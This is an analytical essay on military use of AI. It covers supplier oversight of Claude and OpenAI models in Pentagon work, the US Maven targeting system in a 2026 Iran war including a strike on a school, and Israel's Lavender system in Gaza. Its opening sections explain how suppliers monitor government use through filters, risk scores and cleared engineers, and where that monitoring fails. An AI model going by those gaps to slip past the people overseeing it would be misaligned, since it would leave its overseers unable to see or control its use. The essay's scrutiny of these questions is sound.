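If the Pentagon had used Claude to monitor Americans, Anthropic would probably not have found out. The government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts. It would have had to rely on a leak, or on a remark from one of the contractors that connect Claude to military software. In the one known inquiry of this kind, an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Michael cited the question as evidence of hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection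 to that use.

OpenAI is better placed to check that its limits are followed. It runs the filters itself and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Unlike the Pentagon's internal checks, this is real verification, because the Pentagon is not checking itself.

But the filters can check only what passes through the model. A request to rank sixty vehicles by the likelihood that they carry rockets looks the same whether an officer will study each one or approve the whole list in half an hour. A filter might also be unable to detect whether the people in a set of phone records are American. An engineer who noticed a breach could tell colleagues with the right clearance but not the public, and a company with a valuable contract has a commercial reason to settle the matter quietly.

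OpenAI says its remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. A cloud supplier can credibly threaten this, as Microsoft showed in 2025 when it withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit. Anthropic could also have ended its agreement, but it could not have switched off a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already held.

### The contract rules in NSPM-11

The June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

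Anthropic's way of delivering Claude already came close to meeting this requirement. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with it, because a safety filter that blocks a request prevents use, as does ending a cloud contract after a breach. Officials might resolve the conflict by approving the filters in advance, but OpenAI would then lose the "full discretion" over its safety systems that it says it kept.

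The government is reasonably concerned that a crew under attack could lose its software when a filter misreads a prompt. But a supplier could still have some view of how its system is used without being able to interrupt it. The Pentagon could let a cleared outsider read the risk scores that the government version of Claude already records, without giving anyone the power to stop the model.

Under the memorandum, agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations, testing or exchanging threat intelligence. The public text does not define a pattern, so a supplier cannot tell whether insisting on the same two prohibitions in several negotiations would count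 as one. Klare sees the rule as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

The government could already end most contracts "for convenience", which requires no fault by the supplier. The memorandum instructs all the national security agencies to use that power. A company that refuses one agency's demands now risks losing its business with the others.

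### What a supplier can enforce against the state

A supplier that sues the US government for breach of contract can generally win money, but not an order that the government stop using its product in a prohibited way. The people the terms protect are in a worse position. Neither an American whose records the Pentagon had fed into Claude nor the lorry driver's family would have been a party to Anthropic's contract.

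Anthropic had bargaining power mainly because Claude was hard to replace. Hegseth called the company a national security risk and, in the same announcement, required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. A supplier with a clear technical lead can insist on limits for a while, but its position weakens once a competitor offers something similar on easier terms.

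The Pentagon would have much more trouble avoiding the prohibitions if every leading company insisted on the same ones. The January memo discourages companies from doing so by requiring all of them to allow "any lawful use", and the Washington ruling, if it stands, makes refusal riskier. NSPM-11 also lets agencies adapt open-source models, which they can download and run on their own computers. The licence for such a model might still prohibit some uses, but its publisher would have no filters or on-site engineers to help enforce the prohibitions, and no service to withdraw.

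## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced his break with Anthropic. Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that US forces use to find targets and plan strikes. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military has used AI more in this campaign, Operation Epic Fury, than in any earlier conflict. On 30 April Hegseth assured senators on the Armed Services Committee that the military obeys the law and that people make the decisions. "AI is not making lethal decisions," he said.

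This assurance is a public statement with no legal force of its own, and Hegseth can qualify or drop it at any time. Other rules support it only in part. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to targeting software that runs at a headquarters. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau points out in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that an Army manual makes commanders the final authority for approving targets. But the military can rewrite its manuals, and the Pentagon revised its wider targeting doctrine in April. The law of war holds commanders responsible for their attacks but does not limit where in the process they may use AI.

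### From drone video to a recommended strike

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 for a narrower purpose, to help analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. The software was meant to alert them when something of interest appeared. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that recognising objects solved only part of the problem, because analysts still had to work across eight disconnected screens. Engineers therefore joined military units, studied how they worked and built tools around their decisions. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by Just Security, US forces were using Maven in operations by 2019, when they killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

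*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven now covers most of the targeting cycle. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Possible targets go into a workflow for officers to consider. Since Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, commanders have also been able to request lists of a particular type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. Maven identifies the American unit best placed to attack and proposes a plan, including the direction of approach and the munition. A commander can choose a plan by clicking on a screen. After the strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

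If the vegetable lorry had been in Iran, Maven might have shown it to an officer as an entry in a ranked list, already matched to an aircraft and a bomb. He would still have decided whether to strike, but he would have seen little of the analysis behind the entry unless he looked for it. The ranking and the plan can also depend on the same record of what the target is, so if that record is wrong, every later step can be wrong too while still looking consistent.

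Officials have mostly praised the system's speed. Admiral Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Stanley told the subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". He may have been describing different parts of the process, but he did not explain which part now takes seconds. Hegseth's assurance means very little if that part includes the officer's approval, but is unaffected if it is only the search through sensor data.

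### A target every 86 seconds

According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the joint US-Israeli operation struck more than 1,000 targets in that time. One source counts targets selected and the other counts targets struck, so the figure is less exact than it looks, but it is plausible. The retired general Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, has said that his command built a system that could handle "over a thousand targets every 24 hours" and that Cooper was using it against Iran.

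A more precise figure came from an environmental lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP had brought against Elon Musk's company xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres. In June the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that, with Maven's help, US forces had used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic.

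Stanley also credited xAI's Grok model with greatly increasing the operation's efficiency. Stanley gave the numbers under oath, so they are fairly reliable, but the claim about Grok deserves more caution because the government was trying to show that xAI's electricity mattered to national security. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* pointed out that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself.

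The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. The table turns each figure into the time available for review, assuming that teams work around the clock and only one team reviews each target. The numbers of teams are invented.

| Pace | Average gap between targets | Time per target with ten teams | Time per target with fifty teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
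| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 29 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 42 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |

Fourteen minutes might be enough to confirm that a radar station is still where it was last week, but it is very little time to establish who uses a building in a town. However, the real number of reviewers is not public, and analysts may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, since planners can study fixed sites such as air bases and command centres for months. If Stanley's 96 hours were the first four days, the pace fell to roughly 330 targets a day after the opening day, as one would expect if US forces began with a stock of prepared targets.

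Whether officers rushed their approvals depends heavily on staffing and preparation, about which the Pentagon has published almost nothing, so the arithmetic does not prove that they did. Preparation also carries a risk that the table leaves out, because a file that an analyst completed carefully years ago may now be out of date.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says it is unclear whether analysts can truly assess Maven's recommendations at this pace. In an April 2026 paper, it proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. That rule would not apply to Maven, because an officer approves the strike. Even if it did, a single team working at the opening day's pace would have had about 85 seconds for each decision.

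### Old accuracy figures

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are too old to show how well it worked in Iran. Just Security describes early tests in which the software correctly identified only 60 per cent of tanks, well short of human analysts. Air Force Times gives about the same rate for objects in general and attributes its lower figure for bad conditions to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The tests therefore seem to have taken place before Claude was added to the system, and certainly before the later work on it. No newer accuracy figure was public by early December 2026. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can sift data "often more accurately" than any analyst alone, but he gave no numbers.

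These figures measured how well software recognised objects in images before any analyst had checked the result. Even when they were new, they did not mean that 40 per cent of strikes would hit the wrong target. They also do not count errors in which the software or the analyst correctly recognises a building but relies on an outdated record of its use.

### The school in Minab

That kind of error appears to have caused the worst known civilian loss of the campaign. On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent, and other published counts fall between the two.

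The evidence that the missile was American is strong. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica reported that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump said on 7 March, without providing evidence, that Iran was responsible. Within days, a US official said a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026).

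The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of it. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), The Washington Post used satellite images to show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from as early as 2017. The signs that the building had changed use were therefore about ten years old at the time of the strike, and anyone with an internet connection could see some of them.

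Accounts of how the school became a target rely mainly on unnamed officials, who have told reporters that the military was using outdated intelligence that still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and describes flaws in the target databases that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. Just Security cites later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. That would be more serious than the record-keeping failure a missed note would suggest, because someone would have known about the risk and accepted it.

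Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. The argument is persuasive if the reports are accurate. The school was a fixed building that the military could have checked at any time before the war, so the pressure of the opening day does little to excuse the failure. A war crime would be harder to prove. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

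### Whether AI played a part

No public evidence shows that AI caused the strike. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources. Fecteau, an Army officer writing in a personal capacity, also thinks AI was not the likely cause. He writes, without giving a source, that people had validated the target with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews.

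Other accounts give AI a larger role. Klare writes that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, concluded in a preliminary assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he calls AI's role unclear in the same passage. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes but does not say who reported it or what the AI did.

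Both accounts could be true. A person may have failed to update a record years ago, and Maven may then have put the site on a list because the record still described a naval base. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify faulty intelligence it did not create. This is a reasonable concern about Maven in general, but it doesn't establish what happened in Minab.

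The American military has also made similar mistakes without anyone blaming AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. If the main cause in Minab was an outdated record, removing AI would not have saved the school, but better software might have. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to review.

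Maven's records could probably settle much of the argument. Investigators would need to know whether the system had ranked the site, whether the analyst's note was visible to the officers who approved the strike, and how long they had the file open. The Senate committee's draft of the NDAA would require the Pentagon to keep some of this information. What Maven recorded in February is not known.

### An investigation without published findings

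The military began a formal investigation in March and planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. The findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent called the investigation independent and attributed the delay since then to a need to look further into failures that went back years. That may justify more investigation, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish what it already knew.

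A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. By early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

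Unlike outsiders, military investigators can presumably obtain classified records and question the officers involved. But they report to the command that ran the campaign, so their work is not independent verification. Bellingcat and journalists have done the independent checking so far. They identified the missile and traced the building's history, but they cannot examine the target file.

Congress should have been able to see more, but NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that those leaders did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, was nevertheless confident that a person was in the loop during strikes. He may well have been right, but a person in the loop can still approve a strike on a school. In March, more than 120 Democrats had written to Hegseth to ask about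 the use of AI in the campaign and whether the Pentagon would investigate the school strike as a possible war crime.

### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon had been reducing the staff who might catch such errors. Before the war, Hegseth "dramatically scaled back" the work of an office that Congress had created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, according to Michigan Public. The administration also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine for reducing civilian harm. It could not do so without Congress, because the centre was required by law, an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. That requirement did not stop the department from cutting the staff and money for civilian protection.

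In 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half the staff in the office of the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, and the 2027 budget request proposed cutting its funding as well. These cuts matter for a system like Maven, which engineers keep changing during a war. Stanley said his teams had added new sources of signals intelligence and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Every new source can change what the software recommends, so the updated system has to be tested.

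Military lawyers are another check, since they advise commanders on whether a strike would be lawful. Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. The number of lawyers who reviewed targets in Iran and the time they had for each are not public. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told CNN that the need for legal experts at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it, will only grow.

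Commanders also respond to what their superiors seem to want. The transcript of the April hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request* (2026), shows Senator Reed criticising Hegseth for boasting, just days after the school strike, about "no stupid rules of engagement". A lawyer who wanted another hour to check a target would have had to ask for it under that pressure.

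David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, doubts that methods designed for fighting insurgents would be useful in a war against a country like China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. This may justify a lighter process for mobile targets in the middle of a battle, but the school was a fixed building with a ten-year-old entrance, and a small team could have checked it before the first missile was launched. This does not show that the cuts caused the strike. The record was apparently wrong long before Hegseth took office, and earlier staff had not corrected it either.

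### Is a person's approval enough?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. Nobody appeared for the Pentagon. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

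Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses, later gave O'Connor two reasons for this concern: operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and a flaw in the software's design can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. A faulty rule in Maven could affect every list the system produces, not only the one site that an analyst endangers by misreading a photograph.

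The military argues that AI speeds up the sorting of information and leaves approval to people. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. Software that could process all of it might have found the note about the school. Deptula distinguishes between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it, and nothing published about Iran suggests that Maven launched an attack by itself. Kurilla has also said that more data created a need for more people to review and approve targets. If the Pentagon added enough people, a tenfold increase in targets would not necessarily have reduced the attention each one received.

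This is a good answer to the charge that machines chose whom to kill, but a weaker one to Feldstein, because it shows that officers approved the strikes but not what they could have noticed. In the experiments with drone images and enemy aircraft, people resisted bad advice better when they had something independent to check it against. Officers who checked the Minab target against the outdated record would have found that it matched.

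Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing military tasks. He thinks checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. In his May statement to Congress, Stanley reported the growth in Maven's users and data and the number of targets struck, but gave no figure for civilian deaths or mistaken strikes.

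## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Some of the intelligence officers who worked with Israel's targeting software in Gaza have described the process to journalists. The Israeli army denies most of what they said. More is still known about Israel's process than about the Pentagon's in Iran, because the Pentagon has published almost nothing about how long its officers looked at each target.

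Israel went to war after Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. Two days into the campaign, Herzi Halevi, then head of the armed forces, told the cabinet that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. By day 35 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, compared with roughly 340 for US forces over the first 38 days in Iran.

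### The army's rules

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published an account of its targeting rules in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. According to IDF (2024), a standard operating procedure binds every intelligence officer. A trained analyst must identify each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike before deciding whether to carry it out. Software may never be the sole basis for a target, and commanders may not approve strikes by category.

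On paper, the Israeli army's procedure is stricter than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 because it covers software that only recommends targets. An analyst would have had to examine the evidence against the vegetable lorry before anyone could propose bombing it. But the army wrote the procedure and can revise it, and outsiders have only the army's summary of it.

The two best-known tools are Habsora, which most English reports call the Gospel, and Lavender. The army describes Habsora as a program that combines data from separate sources and suggests buildings or other objects that may have a military use. An analyst is supposed to check the sources behind each suggestion. The Conversation cites a 2023 report that Habsora generates targets "almost automatically". Lavender deals with people. The army calls it a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of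 armed groups, but the officers who spoke to journalists describe it quite differently.

### What six officers described

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies on six anonymous intelligence officers. All had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They said engineers trained the Lavender program on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched for similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

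The officers did not publish the list of characteristics, but the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had written a book about building such a machine. His examples included frequent changes of phone or address and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Anyone whose score passed a threshold was added to a list of potential targets, which held 37,000 people at its peak.

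About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check would miss cases in which a militant had given his phone to another man, such as his brother. "I had zero added value as a human," B. said, apart from stamping his approval. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

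Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home, where the air force could bomb him. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* warns that phone-location data is not accurate enough for targeting decisions, especially where the war has wrecked the communications network.

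Two of the officers said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For some senior commanders, it authorised more than 100. The American general Peter Gersten has said that in the campaign against Islamic State the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission.

The officers disagreed about how long this lasted. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, which is about when the army supposedly stopped requiring checks of Lavender's results. Another, A., said the high civilian limits applied for most of his service. If E. is right, Lavender's unchecked list led to far fewer strikes than its length suggests. Both could be telling the truth if they worked in different operations rooms, but their disagreement makes it impossible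 to estimate deaths from their accounts.

### What a 10 per cent error rate would mean

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. This estimate is valid only if the sample was representative of the full list, and there are good reasons to doubt that it was. B. said that the army lowered the score threshold on days when it ran out of targets. This added people with lower scores, who were more likely to be civilians. He recalled Lavender marking police officers and civil defence workers at such times.

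The check also relied on staff classifying the people in the sample correctly. They were testing for affiliation with Hamas, but Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, and a civil servant is not a lawful target just because Hamas pays his salary. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Its sample size, the split of the list and the rates in the last two rows are invented.

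| Assumption | People wrongly marked, out of 37,000 |
|---|---|
| The 10 per cent rate holds for the whole list | 3,700 |
| The same, allowing for chance in a sample of 400 | About 2,600 to 4,800 |
| The rate is 10 per cent for 20,000 names and 25 per cent for 17,000 added at a lower threshold | 6,250 |
| The 10 per cent rate holds, but one in ten of the people counted as Hamas had a purely civilian role | 7,030 |

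None of these figures is a death toll, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. They also leave out most of the civilians at risk. If Lavender correctly identified a junior militant and the air force killed him at home with 15 relatives and neighbours, the strike would count as a success in the system's accuracy rate.

### The army's answer

The army told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to incriminate people and that its programs are "auxiliary tools". It said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate under IDF directives and international law. It also said that it assesses every strike individually and does not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the army's statement to The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The army says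 the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

Several of these statements describe what the procedure requires. The officers said that commanders had relaxed the rules. Both sides could therefore be describing the same rule, which an analyst could formally satisfy by spending 20 seconds verifying each target. But if analysts independently examined the evidence for each name, as the army says, B.'s account is wrong, at least as a description of general practice.

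The army's description of Lavender as a database is less convincing. In a 2023 lecture reported by +972 Magazine, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that learned from known militants and rated other people by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The tool was already in use in 2021, so it may have been a predecessor of Lavender, but the army evidently had software that did more than organise files.

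The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* fairly argues in the army's defence that estimating civilian deaths does not amount to trying to cause them. B. himself said that strikes remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage". A cyber intelligence expert told the newspaper's partner, The Media Line, that such software can help planners reduce the harm by changing a bomb's type or direction. The technology can be used this way, but that does not establish what limit commanders applied to the estimates. The officers complained that the limit was high and fixed in advance, and that the software often miscounted the people in a house.

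### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published figures from an internal army database that listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead by May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The report, reposted by AURDIP as *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, counts everyone else as a civilian. This probably overstates the civilian share, since the army cannot have identified every dead militant. The army's public estimates of militants killed were much higher but inconsistent, falling from 17,000 to 14,000 within two months in 2024 before rising to 20,000. The database fits the officers' accounts of heavy civilian losses, but it covers the whole war, including ground fighting, so it cannot show how many of the dead Lavender had marked.

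The documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. Its title is the army's acronym for collateral damage. The directors interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers (+972 Magazine, *'NAZA'*, 2026). According to Time Out (2026), one of the men designed Lavender, an algorithm that detected Hamas operatives through their phones. His account is further evidence against the "simply a database" description. But the film is not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 report, because Abraham worked on both and the directors had already used some of the testimony in earlier articles.

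One officer in the film describes hundreds of cases in which he knew from the sound of a television or a crying baby that families were at home, and approved the strike anyway. A rule requiring more human attention than B.'s 20-second check might have helped the people whom Lavender marked by mistake, but it would not have helped those families, because the officer already knew they were there.

The army replied the next day that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or even whether they had served. In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, it argued that the interviewees had seen only the early, intelligence stages of targeting and were speculating about the rest. *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that the army denied ever authorising a strike expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians, which one interviewee had alleged. The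 army also denied using fixed limits, such as 20 civilians for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that it also denied ignoring the results of strikes.

The argument about early stages is somewhat convincing, because an intelligence officer may not see a legal adviser reject a strike later in the process. It is less convincing as a response to B., because he described the identification stage, where he worked. Written orders and strike records should easily settle the dispute over fixed limits, but the army has not released them.

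It is also unclear how much of the destruction depended on AI. Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without it. RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded more narrowly in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy as Israel's reason for using AI. Yet according to Yedioth Ahronoth, Netanyahu told Halevi, "I don't care about targets", and ordered him to bring down buildings. A government willing to bomb without targets might have caused much of the damage with less use of AI, though it would have found it harder to present each strike as a separate legal decision.

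### Investigators and courts

The army's own investigators are best placed to find out what happened because they can question officers, read orders and obtain any records Lavender kept. After the release of the film *NAZA*, IDF spokesmen said that independent enforcement mechanisms examine "specific suspicions" against soldiers, and that soldiers who witness violations, including those interviewed for the film, must report them. The interviewees had asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

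An inquiry into individual suspicions is also badly suited to this case, because the officers' main allegation is about the policy. If commanders approved a 20-second check, an officer who carried one out did not disobey orders. The Military Advocate General, who decides on criminal investigations, also heads the legal service that advises the army on targeting. The army can act quickly when a strike plainly broke its rules. It dismissed two officers within days of the April 2024 drone strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. No comparable findings about Lavender or Habsora are public.

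In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required the army to have well-founded information about the person it attacks, and required an independent investigation afterwards into how precisely the army identified the target. For Lavender, that standard would mean much more than confirming that a voice is male. But no public judgment has applied it to the software, and Israeli law largely bars Gaza residents from suing the state for compensation over the war.

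International courts are more independent but have much less access. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ordered Israel to preserve evidence relevant to South Africa's genocide case. The order arguably covers targeting records, but the court has no inspectors to check that the army keeps them. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister Yoav Gallant in November 2024, mainly over starvation and the obstruction of aid. Neither court has ruled on AI targeting.

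UN bodies have gone further in public, although they haven't seen the software either. A UN special committee criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight in November 2024. A separate commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel rejects, but that finding did not depend on how Lavender worked. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender itself violates humanitarian law. The argument is strongest if, as the officers say, Lavender's outputs were adopted automatically, because then nobody took feasible steps to verify each target.

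### Weapons suppliers and Microsoft

States that sell Israel weapons can stop deliveries, but they too depend heavily on what Israel tells them. In May 2024 the Biden administration reported that Israel had probably used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law, but said it lacked the information to confirm individual cases. Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences that September because of concerns about how Israel treated detainees and handled aid. It said it could not reach a conclusion about how Israel conducted the fighting, partly because it lacked evidence. Neither government made its sales conditional on how Israel used targeting software.

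American pressure may still have had some effect. The officers told +972 Magazine that it was one reason the army stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. They also said most homes were already damaged or destroyed, and E. thought the main reason was to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon.

The clearest penalty came from a company, Microsoft. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe, and that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. Three months earlier, Microsoft had announced that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people there, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own computers.

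Microsoft's second review relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not examine the customer's files. Microsoft found evidence in these records for parts of the report. On 25 September it said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company made no finding about airstrikes and did not claim to have examined Lavender or Habsora. Its other work for the Israeli military continued.

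Microsoft could enforce its terms because the data was on its servers, an advantage Anthropic lacked with the copy of Claude it had given the Pentagon. But Microsoft acted only after journalists reported what its customer was doing. By then, according to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre, and sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. That October, The Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's main cloud contract with Amazon and Google bars both companies from suspending services, even if the government breaks their terms of use.

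## British and Australian defence rules on AI

Britain and Australia have published the rules their armed forces must follow when they adopt AI, whereas much of what the public knows about AI targeting in Gaza and Iran came from leaks and unnamed officials. Both countries' rules cover decision-support software as well as weapons. Outsiders can therefore read what officials are supposed to do, but have much more trouble finding out whether officials comply.

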